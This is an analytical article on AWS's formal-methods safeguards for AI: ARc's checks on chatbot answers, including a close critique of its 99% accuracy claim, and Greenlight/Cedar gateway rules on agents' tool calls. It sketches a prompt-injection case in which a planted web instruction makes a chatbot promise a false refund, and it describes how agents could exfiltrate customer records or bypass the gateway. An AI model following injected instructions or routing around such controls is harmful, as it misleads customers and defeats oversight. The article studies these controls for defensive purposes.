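ARc works in what AWS calls detect mode, so it returns findings and never blocks an answer. The customer's own application decides whether to show the answer, have the language model rewrite it, ask the user a question or return a standard message. AWS Greenlight, by contrast, blocks an agent's requests to other software if they break the rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

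AWS recommends an action for each finding. The application should show a Valid answer and have the chatbot rewrite an Invalid one, or withhold it if several attempts fail. A Satisfiable answer usually needs its missing conditions added. If the finding is TranslationAmbiguous or Impossible, the application should ask the user to clarify. These are only recommendations, so how far users can rely on the answers depends partly on the customer's application, which could log every finding and still show every answer.

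AWS also suggests that companies keep a record of each check, including the premises, the claims, the rules that supported or contradicted them and the version of the policy. This seems one of the more useful features for a bank or an insurer, because if a customer later complains about an answer, the company can see which rule supported it and what facts ARc assumed.

An answer with several claims can produce several findings, and AWS advises customers to act on the worst one. Its sample code for doing so ranks NoTranslations as better than Valid, so an answer that is partly Valid and partly untranslatable counts as Valid overall, though AWS elsewhere tells customers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign. A developer who copied the sample and checked only the overall result would miss the warning about the fake doctor's note.

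The check may also fail to run. AWS offers three ways to call it, and two require the developer to mark the text that ARc should examine. If the developer forgets, the request succeeds without an error message and the answer goes unchecked. The only sign is a usage counter in the response that stays at zero, and AWS advises customers to confirm that it is above zero.

### What it doesn't replace

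ARc is one of several safeguards in a product called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Others include content filters, which look for harmful material, and topic policies, which keep a chatbot away from subjects the customer has ruled out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* advises customers to combine these with ARc. ARc ignores answers that have nothing to do with the policy and can't report that they are off-topic.

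ARc also does not protect against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. ARc checks whatever text it receives. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a web page that makes a chatbot state, wrongly, that a customer has met every condition for a refund. ARc could translate that false statement into premises and might then label a promise of the refund Valid. AWS tells customers to use content filters to detect such attacks.

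Some checks are also simpler without a language model. AWS gives the example of testing whether a password meets certain requirements. Ordinary code can examine the password character by character, but ARc would have to translate it first, which could introduce an error.

### Languages, regions and limits

ARc supports only US English. It is available in seven AWS regions, the areas where AWS runs its data centres. Three are in the United States (Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon) and three in Europe (Frankfurt, Ireland and Paris). AWS added the seventh, Sydney, on 16 June 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The chatbot can run on a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Google, according to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Each guardrail, the bundle of safeguards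 a customer attaches to an application, can include up to two policies, according to the same announcement.

A source document can be at most 5 megabytes and 50,000 characters long, but customers can split a longer one and merge the parts into a single policy. ARc may run out of time on exponents or irrational numbers. If any part of a text is encoded, for example in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, ARc might not evaluate any of the text, including the parts in plain English. AWS charges for every check, whatever the finding.

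An and colleagues report that the check also adds an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, mainly because of the three translations. Most chatbots display an answer word by word as the language model produces it, but ARc can only check a complete answer. If a company wants to check every answer before users read it, they have to wait for both the full answer and the check.

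## What the claimed 99% accuracy measures

When ARc became generally available in August 2025, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models) and promised customers "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations. In the accompanying blog post, AWS described the figure as "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS did not name a test, dataset or formula for accuracy in either place. It repeated the claim in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (November 2025) and when it opened the service in Sydney in June 2026, still without naming a test. The AWS user guide for ARc gives no accuracy figure.

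Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted the first version of the ARc paper in November 2025, three months after the launch. The later version, by An and colleagues, has mostly the same authors. In both versions, ARc's reported score is above 99% on a measure called soundness. AWS's figure probably refers to soundness too, because no other score for ARc on An and colleagues' main test reaches 99%. ARc's accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all verdicts that are right, was 42% on that test. If "detecting correct responses" means accepting correct answers, ARc scored 15%.

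### The main test

An and colleagues started with 391 questions about 59 policy documents from ConditionalQA, an existing collection of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. The collection includes correct answers to 377 of them, and the documents don't answer the other 14.

They then made 172 wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones. In 112 of them, they changed "yes" to "no" but kept the condition, so "Yes, if you have worked here for a year" would become "No, if you have worked here for a year". These should be Invalid. In another 56, they deleted the condition, leaving only "Yes" in this example, and these should be Satisfiable. The last four merged contradictory answers and should be Impossible.

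This gave 563 pairs of questions and answers, of which 186 were not valid. ARc checked each pair three times, because language models can translate the same text differently on different occasions, so there were 1,689 decisions. ARc's own software translated the documents into rules, and nobody corrected them. At the default setting, where all three translations must agree, these were the results:

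| | Valid | Any other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong, incomplete or unanswerable | 10 | 548 |

Several different scores follow from these four numbers:

- Measured soundness is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong Valid verdicts. That is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that ARc approved, 10 of 558, or 1.8%.
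- Precision is the share of approved answers that were correct, 169 of 179, or 94.4%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that ARc approved, 169 of 1,131, or 14.9%.

A program that approved every answer would have been right 67% of the time, because that share of the answers was correct. ARc's ordinary accuracy was lower because it failed to approve 962 correct answers.

About one in 18 of the answers ARc approved was wrong. These results do not support Cook's claim on Software Engineering Daily (2026) that ARc helps customers "only produce correct statements".

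Since the solver approves only what follows from its formulas, the wrong approvals almost certainly came from bad translations, either of the documents or of the answers. Cook gives a similar explanation on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. After describing how ARc compares several translations of a question, he says, "That's why we're 99%, not 100%." AWS's advertising blurs the distinction between the solver's proofs and the translations they depend on. At the preview in 2024, AWS wrote that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", and the Sydney announcement offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in the same sentence as the 99%. But the 99% can only have come from testing, because no proof covers the translation and its failure rate has to be measured on examples.

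Ten wrong approvals are also too few for a precise score. If the 1,689 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for measured soundness would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%, so the true value could be slightly below An and colleagues' target of 99%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the decisions are three attempts at each of 563 pairs.

### The score depends on the chatbot

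A wrong approval requires a wrong answer, so measured soundness depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. If q is the share of its answers that are wrong, then:

measured soundness = 1 − q × false positive rate

In the test, q was 33%, and 1 − 0.33 × 0.018 is 0.994. The next table shows what would happen with other chatbots if ARc's false positive rate and recall stayed the same.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Measured soundness | Precision |
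|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 33% (the test) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 98.4% | 48% |

With the worst chatbot in the table, more than half of the approved answers would be wrong, but measured soundness would drop by only one percentage point. Even if every answer were wrong, measured soundness would still be 98.2%.

A checker that never returns Valid scores 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their metric rewards such abstention and say it needs to be read together with recall, which would be zero for this checker.

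Recall doesn't reveal the opposite fault, which is approving too many answers. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and the checker approves everything. Measured soundness is then 99% and recall is 100%, although the checker has caught no errors. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Bayless and colleagues wrote that soundness above 99% indicated "a near-zero false positive rate". That doesn't follow, since this checker's false positive rate is 100%. In the later version, An and colleagues report soundness and the false positive rate separately, which is better. ARc's false positive rate was low. That rate is more useful than soundness for comparing checkers because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong.

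An and colleagues chose measured soundness over precision because their customers, companies whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. The same convention is common in safety-critical engineering, where 99% reliability is called "two nines". The choice is reasonable for a company estimating its total exposure, but a person reading an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, which is what precision measures.

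They also defend the low recall. If ARc doesn't approve an answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a human agent, so they regard withholding a correct answer as a deferral rather than a failure. In a regulated business, wrongly telling someone they qualify for an interest-free loan can do much more harm than making them wait.

But the number of deferrals could be large. In *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), AWS vice president Shawn Bice gives the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. Bice was talking about AWS Greenlight, but the same volume can be applied to ARc. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 10% are wrong. At the rates from the test, ARc would approve about 13,400 correct answers and 180 wrong ones. It would leave more than 86,000 for revision or staff review, and almost nine in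 ten of those would already be correct. Employees who have to review that many correct answers may stop reading them closely.

The 99.4% also applies only if the company rejects every answer that ARc doesn't label Valid. An and colleagues counted an Invalid answer that ARc labelled Satisfiable as a correct rejection. A company that shows Satisfiable answers with a warning, as AWS suggests, could therefore show its users wrong answers that the researchers counted as rejected.

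### How other checkers did

An and colleagues ran the same test on other methods. *LINC* (2023) describes a system that, like ARc, uses a language model to translate text into logic and a theorem prover to decide what follows. Other methods give a language model the document, the question and the answer, and have it judge the answer without formal logic. In this test the single judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and "extended thinking" means that it reasoned at length before giving a verdict. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a language model.

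| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Measured soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| Three judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| One judge, extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
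| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 86.3% |

Only LINC and ARc reached 99%, and ARc approved more than twice as many correct answers as LINC. LINC gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases because it couldn't formalize the text, compared with five cases for ARc. Any result other than Valid counted as a rejection, so these failures couldn't lower LINC's measured soundness.

The judges approved more wrong answers than ARc but also many more correct ones, so their precision was close to ARc's, at 92.7% for the judge with extended thinking and 92.4% for the three judges that had to agree. A user who saw only approved answers would have found nearly the same share of errors with any of these methods.

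Whether ARc is better than the judge with extended thinking depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and the rates from the test hold, ARc approves about 134 correct answers and two wrong ones, while the judge approves 495 correct answers and nine wrong ones. The judge's measured soundness would be 99.1%, so it would also meet An and colleagues' target. Compared with ARc, the judge approves roughly 50 more correct answers for each additional wrong one. ARc is therefore the better choice if a wrong approval harms the company more than about 50 deferrals do. That could easily be true for a mortgage lender, but probably not for a shop whose chatbot explains how to return shoes.

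Newer language models would probably be better judges than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They might also improve ARc, which relies on language models for its translations, and An and colleagues expect them to. So the comparison in the table could shift in either direction.

In another experiment, the three judges received ARc's extracted rules instead of the document. Their false positive rate fell from 5.0% to 3.5% and measured soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, but recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. These judges had no solver, so ARc may approve fewer answers partly because it reduces a document to explicit rules, regardless of what applies them. When the judges received both the rules and the document, they approved more correct and more incorrect answers than with the document alone.

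### What agreement between translations adds

With a single translation, ARc performed much like the three judges. It approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones, while the judges approved 30 and 366. Requiring three translations to agree eliminated 17 of ARc's approvals of wrong answers, but also 148 of its approvals of correct ones. Precision rose only from 92.2% to 94.4% because both kinds of approval became rarer.

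Requiring agreement helped the judges less. A single judge without extended thinking approved 35 wrong answers, and requiring three to agree reduced this only to 30. One likely reason is that judges only have to agree on a verdict, while ARc compares the meaning of the formulas. It can therefore detect when two translations differ on the facts of the case, even if both would have led to Valid.

Lowering the threshold to two out of three added 22 correct approvals and four wrong ones. That is a poor tradeoff for a cautious company, and it supports AWS's advice to improve the variable descriptions before changing the threshold.

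### What vetting adds

All of these results come from rules that nobody had corrected. AWS tells customers that the quality of results depends on how well they define the policy, so a company that checks its rules carefully should do better than the main test suggests. The evidence for this comes from Ryanair's refund policy, which An and colleagues spent several hours correcting.

They wrote 62 test cases for it. Some were sentences copied from the policy, a language model generated others, and three people wrote the rest. Of these, 44 should have been Valid and 18 should not. The results before and after the corrections were:

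| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Measured soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The increase in recall is encouraging, and a company with many customers could spread those hours over many conversations. But ARc still approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

The 100% is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the test included only 18 wrong answers. If ARc approved 15% of all wrong answers to questions about this policy, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of approving none of those 18. The test therefore can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 15%. An and colleagues had also run some of the test cases while correcting the rules, and kept only about a third aside. If that third had the same proportion of wrong answers as the rest, it contained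 about six.

### Revising answers until they pass

ARc's findings can also help a chatbot correct its answers. An and colleagues collected customer policies from six businesses and vetted the rules. Whenever ARc didn't find an answer Valid, they gave ARc's feedback to a language model and asked it to revise the answer. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers. If the chatbot says an employee qualifies for leave after two years but doesn't mention the required form, ARc returns a scenario in which the employee never submitted it. The chatbot can then improve its answer by adding that the employee must submit the form to qualify.

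Within five rounds of revision, 69% of the initially Satisfiable answers and 83% of the initially Invalid ones became Valid. Revision worked less well for NoTranslations (40%) and TranslationAmbiguous (25%), where the policy model often lacked a variable or had two that overlapped. None of the Impossible answers became Valid, which makes sense, because rewording an answer can't remove a contradiction from the rules or the question.

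The 46% is based on ARc's own verdicts, however, and an answer can become Valid without becoming correct. A chatbot told that the result depends on a form might write "since you have submitted the form", and ARc might treat this invention as a premise. Repeated attempts also give ARc more chances to approve a wrong answer. If a chatbot wrote four wrong versions in a row, each with an independent 1.8% chance of approval, ARc would have about a 7% chance of approving at least one. Real revisions aren't independent, and many fix the error, so this calculation only illustrates the risk.

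An and colleagues examined this further on the ConditionalQA questions, using unvetted rules and up to ten rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 3.7. The share of answers that ARc rated Valid rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. They then had other checkers judge the final answers. By their figures, the three-judge ensemble rejected about 43% of the answers that ARc had approved. A judge using FACTS Grounding, which checks whether the source document supports each part of an answer, rejected about 26%.

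These rejections don't show how many of the revised answers were wrong, because both judges also reject many correct answers. In the main test, the ensemble failed to approve 68% of the correct answers and the FACTS Grounding judge 29%. At the same rates, they would have rejected at least as many of the revised answers as they did even if every one had been correct.

The results are clearer for the 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable. After ten rounds, ARc had approved an answer to only one of them. When An and colleagues repeated the process with judges in place of ARc, the three-judge ensemble approved answers to nine, and the other judges approved answers to all 14. This suggests that a chatbot can't easily get ARc to approve a bad answer by rewriting it repeatedly, although 14 questions is a small sample.

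### What would make the number more convincing

An and colleagues list several limits of their work. The most important for the 99% figure is that they made most of the wrong answers mechanically, and these may not resemble the mistakes of real chatbots. Changing a "yes" to a "no" often produces a blatant error, while a chatbot might get a deadline slightly wrong or overlook an exception three pages away. Because the alterations rearrange material already in the answers, the altered answers probably contain few of the invented facts that ARc can mistake for premises. An and colleagues leave tests on naturally occurring mistakes to future work.

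They also say that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help. Delay is another limit, because each revision adds a check of 5 to 15 seconds. With three revisions and four checks, a customer could wait 20 seconds to a minute for the checks, plus the time the chatbot needs to write.

Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of ARc. An and colleagues have not released their altered version of ConditionalQA, so other researchers can't repeat the main test exactly. They could run a similar one, since anyone with an AWS account can send ARc questions.

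A customer can learn more from a test on its own policy. AWS generates a fidelity report for each policy model, with scores for how much of the source document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. The report helps find missing rules, but it doesn't measure how often ARc approves a wrong answer. To measure that, the customer would have to collect wrong answers its chatbot has actually given and count how many ARc approves. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 wrong answers, chosen independently and kept out of the vetting, and ARc would have to approve none of them.

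## Enforcing rules on what agents may do

An agent acts on other software through tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and give a value for each of its fields. If a customer of an online shop wants money back for a broken lamp, the shop's agent might call a tool named issueRefund with these values:

- orderId: 7731
- amount: 120
- reason: "Lampshade arrived broken"

ARc needs language models to work out what a chatbot's answer claims before a solver can check it. With an agent's call, an ordinary program can compare 120 with a limit of 500, so there is no translation to get wrong and no wait of several seconds. The analyst Frank Dickson made a similar point in comments carried by CBINEWS. An agent may respond to the same question in two different ways, but each of its calls consists of a name, fields and values, which are very well suited to logical checks.

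The program also checks the action itself rather than a description of it. The 120 in the tool call is the amount the refund tool will pay out, whereas a chatbot can write "I've refunded your lamp" without refunding anything.

However, a language model still chooses the values. If the lamp cost $12 and the agent misread the order, the program still allows the refund because it is within the limit. Some fields also contain prose, which is as hard to check as a chatbot's answer. A rule can easily restrict which addresses an agent may email, but it can't easily restrict what the email says. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* gives "never share customer data" as an example of a rule that is easy to write and hard to test.

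Rules are even harder to enforce on coding agents, because these agents often have a tool that takes a whole command for the computer to run as a single value. To apply a rule to that command, software would have to work out what it does. It's usually easier to restrict the agent's surroundings, such as the files it can open and the network destinations it can reach.

### A refund limit in Cedar

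Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. AWS uses it in the Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. Companies can write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them from plain English. The language model is used only for drafting, which is finished before the agent starts work.

A separate program called a gateway receives the agent's tool calls and passes on the ones the rules allow. Neither the agent nor someone who misleads it can edit the rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, the other analyst in the CBINEWS article, points out that if a deceptive instruction leads an agent to try something it shouldn't, the gateway can still stop it. This protects against prompt injection better than ARc does, although a misled agent can still make any call the rules permit.

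Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. It allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Here is a refund limit, with shorter names than AgentCore uses:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request acts on, which this rule leaves open. The last line tests a value from the tool call. Suppose the support agent makes two calls:

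| Call | Does the permit rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| issueRefund, amount 120 | Yes, because 120 is at most 500 | Allow |
| issueRefund, amount 900 | No, because 900 is more than 500 | Deny |

Cedar denies the second call because no permit rule matches it, even though the rule doesn't mention refusing large refunds. It would also deny a call to a tool that nobody had thought about.

Now suppose the shop doesn't refund items from its final sale and adds a second rule:

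```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.finalSale };
```

If the lamp came from the final sale, Cedar now denies the $120 refund, because a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. But if the agent fills in the finalSale field, it can enter the wrong value and get approval for a refund that the rule should have blocked. The shop would do better to take finalSale from its order records. The refund amount doesn't have this weakness, because the gateway checks the same agent-entered number that the refund tool pays.

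When Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for example because the rule tests a field that the request doesn't have, it ignores that rule. Ignoring a permit rule is safe, because Cedar then denies the call unless another rule permits it, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a prohibition. Cedar therefore comes with a validator that checks the rules against a schema, which lists the fields each request can contain and their types. The validator reports most such errors before anyone uses the rules.

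### What a solver can prove before the rules take effect

The designers of Cedar left out loops and other features that would make rules hard to analyse. As a result, software can turn a set of Cedar rules into formulas and give them to an SMT solver. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the conditions of the permit rules, and F₁, F₂ and so on are those of the forbid rules, Cedar allows a request exactly when:

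(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …)

The symbol ∨ means "or". A company can then ask the solver questions, as the owner of the storage bucket did.

The solver can check whether a rule can ever apply. Suppose a shop wants to permit refunds up to $500 and refunds above $5,000, which a manager has already approved, but the rule joins the two conditions with "and" instead of "or". No amount is both at most $500 and more than $5,000, so the solver reports that the rule never matches. Without this check, the shop might not notice the mistake until the agent failed to pay a large refund.

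The solver can also find a permit rule that has no effect because forbid rules block every request it matches. A forbid rule F makes a permit rule P ineffective when no request satisfies P ∧ ¬F. Similarly, the solver can show that a rule permitting refunds up to $300 is redundant when another permits them up to $500.

Comparing two versions of the rules is probably the most useful check in daily work. If someone tidies up the refund limit and writes `<` where the old rule had `<=`, the solver finds that the two versions treat a refund of exactly $500 differently. If it finds no request that they treat differently, the edit hasn't changed what the rules allow, even if the text has changed.

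Two Cedar rules can't contradict each other the way the rules from Ryanair's refund policy did, because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule and every request gets one decision. Cedar tools report a conflict when a forbid rule partly or completely cancels a permit rule. The company may have intended this, as with the final sale, so a person has to review the reported conflict.

In *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), four AWS employees tell startups that automated reasoning controls agents' actions "with full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA". For Cedar rules, "full coverage" is fair if it means every request the schema can express, but the checks don't show whether the rules are sensible. If the shop meant to set the limit at $50 and somebody typed $500, the rule can still apply, conflicts with no other rule and passes every check.

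The gateway's own software could also fail to follow the rules. Amazon has written a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and has proved that in this model a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. A separate program, written in Rust for speed, makes the real decisions. Amazon tests it by giving it and the Lean model millions of randomly generated inputs and comparing their results. This testing is unusually thorough, but it doesn't prove that the Rust program always matches the model.

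### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Cedar evaluates each call separately. If the agent mistakenly sends the lamp refund a second time, the rule permits both calls because each is for $120. To prevent this, the shop would have to supply the refund history itself, for example by adding a field with the total already refunded on the order.

AWS Greenlight enforces rules outside the agent, as AgentCore Policy and the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released in April, already did. Dickson told CBINEWS that this approach wasn't new, but credited Greenlight with three additions. Before rules take effect, a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

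A suitable language for such rules is temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "previously" to ordinary logic. Cook discusses its use for specifying agents' behaviour in Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*. A shop's rule might be:

always (refund → previously identityCheck)

That is, whenever the agent issues a refund, it has already checked the customer's identity.

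Testing can't cover every sequence of tool calls an agent might make. With ten tools and a task of 20 calls, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the different values in each call's fields. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take more than 3,000 years.

Wheatley describes AWS's alternative as showing that a policy holds in one scenario and then trusting it in every other. A proof doesn't work like that, since one favourable scenario says very little about the rest. A standard way to cover sequences of any length is induction. Suppose the gateway keeps a note, V, that starts as false and becomes true when the identity tool reports success. It permits a refund only when V is true. The proof has two parts:

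1. At the start, the agent has issued no refund, so it hasn't broken the rule.
2. If the agent hasn't broken the rule so far, no permitted call can break it. A refund requires V to be true, and V can only have become true through an earlier identity check. Any other call issues no refund.

The agent therefore can't break the rule, however many calls it makes. Greenlight may use a different method, but any method has to cover all possible sequences of calls without listing them.

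This small proof also has a gap, because V records that the agent has checked somebody's identity but not whose. An agent that handles two customers in one task could check the first and refund the second, and the proof would still be correct. The shop needs a separate note for each customer, and a rule that the customer in the refund must match the customer in the check. A solver will find this problem only if somebody has written that requirement down.

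Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. A support agent may need to read customer records and send email, but an agent with both permissions can send customer records out of the company. Neither permission looks wrong in a list, and a person who approved them months apart may never have considered them together. A solver can find the path from tools that read private data to tools that send data out if its input labels both kinds.

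The remedy is less obvious. A rule that forbids all email after the agent has opened a customer record would close the path, but it would also stop the agent from confirming the refund to the customer. A better rule would permit email only to the customer whose record the agent opened. Even then, the agent could put another customer's details in the message, and preventing that would require checking the message's prose.

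### Drafting and approving the rules

Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination until a team approves it. According to Pogorelec, a language model drafts the rules from documents the team chooses, such as procedures and security standards, and the team can add logs of past tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicts and shows what a proposed change would block in hypothetical scenarios and among recorded calls. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight installs them at the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. It can later propose changes based on records of the agent's recent activity, and the team must approve those changes too.

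KBY Technologies, citing a report by IT Pro, says Greenlight starts with baseline rules against things like data sharing and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than anyone intended.

Drafting rules from logs can capture a company's real practice, which often differs from its handbook. Mzekandaba reports that AWS expects this to help in "catching nuances that were never written down". But logs also record bad habits. If the shop's agent has regularly skipped the identity check for small refunds, a language model could draft a rule that allows it. Only someone who knows why the check exists can tell whether the exception is deliberate.

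AWS does not appear to have published an error rate for the rules that Greenlight drafts. Many first translations of Texas law failed Amrollahi and colleagues' round-trip check, which suggests caution. Limits on tool calls are often simpler than statutes, so Greenlight's error rate could be much lower. A company could measure the rate on its own rules by having staff write one set by hand and a language model draft another from the same documents. A solver would then search for calls that the two sets treat differently, which would be more reliable than reading them side by side. Each difference would come from a mistake in one of the sets or an ambiguity in the documents.

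The preview of blocked calls helps the team spot rules that are too strict, such as one that would have stopped 400 ordinary refunds last month. A rule that is too lenient blocks nothing, so it looks harmless in the same preview. This limitation matters particularly for later changes. According to CBINEWS, AWS expects Greenlight to ask people for help less often as its rules improve. Some of those improvements will presumably permit calls that the old rules stopped, so the people approving them also need to see what a change would newly allow.

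Bellamkonda observes that people who approve an agent's actions one by one eventually start to miss things. Approving rules instead requires far fewer decisions, but a carelessly approved rule applies to every later call. There may still be many rules. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants to use Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

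A company's departments have to agree on a rule before anyone can approve it, and Bellamkonda expects security, legal, communications and finance staff all to want a say. AWS seems to expect customers to need help with this. According to Millward, Garman told consultancies and other partner companies at AWS's annual conference that customers would need the partners' knowledge of each industry. The research firm IDC sees an opportunity for these partners to sell ready-made packs of rules for regulated industries. Such packs could save a small bank a lot of work, but any mistake in a popular one would reach many banks at once.

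### What the proofs take for granted

Mzekandaba quotes Garman, AWS's chief executive, as saying that the logic eliminates any "chance of misinterpretation" and leaves agents unable to break the rules they are given. The first claim is too strong, because a language model can misinterpret the company's documents when it drafts the rules, and the second is true only under certain assumptions. AWS's documentation is much more careful than Garman. Dickson praises a page on Greenlight's limits that lists what each kind of verdict assumes, including how the analysis treats rounding.

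The analysis assumes that tools report their results accurately. If a fault makes the identity tool report success for a stranger, V becomes true and the gateway permits the refund. The proof about the order of the calls is still correct, but it doesn't cover whether the identity tool works.

Greenlight can also use only the information in the rules and the tool calls. Dickson notes, for example, that it can't determine who is an administrator unless one of them supplies that information. A rule that only administrators may approve refunds above $500 therefore needs a trustworthy source for each person's role, such as the company's login system, rather than an agent's own statement that it is working for an administrator.

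A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, and the effect depends on whether the rule permits or forbids. Suppose the shop permits refunds of up to $500 but forbids them to customers in the "UK", because a separate office deals with those customers. If the order system stores the country as "United Kingdom", the forbid rule doesn't match and the refund goes through. If the shop instead permits refunds only to customers in the "US" and the order system stores "USA", the gateway refuses every refund. Both mistakes are easy to make, but customers complain about the second within hours and somebody corrects the rule. Companies therefore have good reason to write narrow permit rules where they can, and to keep forbid rules for things that no permit rule should ever allow.

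A mistake about units can cause the same kind of trouble. If the shop writes its limit as 50,000 because it thinks the refund tool counts in cents, but the tool counts in dollars, the gateway will permit a refund of $50,000. A solver would accept this rule because it processes the number without its unit.

All relevant actions must also pass through the gateway. Greenlight checks permissions only for the gateway and runtime (the environment in which the agent runs) that the customer names, and AWS's documentation warns that this doesn't rule out the agent reaching another gateway. An agent might also hold credentials that let it use a database directly. KBY Technologies notes that an agent running under a broad role in AWS's permission system has all of that role's access. At the same conference, AWS announced that every agent would get an identity with its own credentials, which should make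 routes around the gateway easier to find and close. Access Analyzer addresses a related problem by listing outside access.

Finally, some checks are inconclusive, as when Zelkova returns "unknown". A company that treats such a check as a pass has no proof for the rule being checked. Dickson recommends reading every verdict of the form "verified, provided that …" as a list of things the company must still check for itself.

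### How much a gateway improves the odds

At Garman's error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, if errors are independent and can't be corrected. For a 99% chance under the same assumptions, its error rate could be no higher than about 0.001% per step.

The success rate depends heavily on whether errors are independent. An error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps means one error per task on average, however the errors are distributed. If every task contained exactly one error, none would succeed, but if all the errors fell in one task out of 1,000, with the agent getting every step of it wrong, 99.9% would succeed. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because an agent that misunderstands a request at the start is likely to get many later steps wrong, and because some tasks are harder than others. The true success rate at Garman's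 error rate is therefore probably higher than 37%.

Preethi C N, the AWS director responsible for AgentCore, told Millward that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". Enforcement concerns only the calls that break a rule, so this does not mean that the agent's success rate in Garman's calculation rises to 100%. The refund limit still permits errors such as the $120 refund for a $12 lamp, or a correct amount paid on the wrong order.

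The benefit therefore depends on what share of the agent's errors the rules forbid. The next table is again based on Garman's error rate and the assumption of independence, and on the further assumption that whenever the gateway refuses a call, the agent makes the right call instead.

| Share of errors that the rules forbid | Chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 10% | 41% |
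| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

AWS does not appear to have published, for any customer, the share of an agent's possible mistakes that the gateway could stop. That share must vary a great deal. Exact rules can describe almost all of the job of an agent that moves money between a few known accounts, so the gateway could stop most of its possible mistakes. An agent that answers complaints will mostly make mistakes like choosing the wrong remedy, which the rules permit because that remedy is right for other customers.

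The agent also won't always recover from a refused call. If it gives up when the gateway refuses one, its chance of completing the task stays at 37%, however good the rules are. But the rules still change how tasks fail. If they forbid half of the errors, half of the failed tasks end with a refused call and the other half with a mistake that takes effect. For a bank, an unfinished payment is much better than a wrong one, even though Garman's calculation counts both as failures.

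Leaving a task unfinished can cause harm. Suppose an airline's agent rebooks a traveller by first cancelling the old flight, which the rules permit, and then trying to book a new one that costs more than the agent's limit. The gateway refuses the booking, and the traveller has no flight even though every decision followed the rules. The airline could prevent this by permitting a cancellation only after the agent has reserved a replacement. Greenlight supports this kind of rule, which depends on earlier steps. But somebody has to think of the rule, or at least use the solver to check whether a permitted sequence can leave a traveller without a seat.

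A gateway also can't make an agent act. It can block a refund that the agent tries to pay too early, but it can't do anything if the agent never sends the call. A requirement such as "pay every approved refund within five days" needs a different mechanism, perhaps a program that checks the records each night for unpaid refunds.

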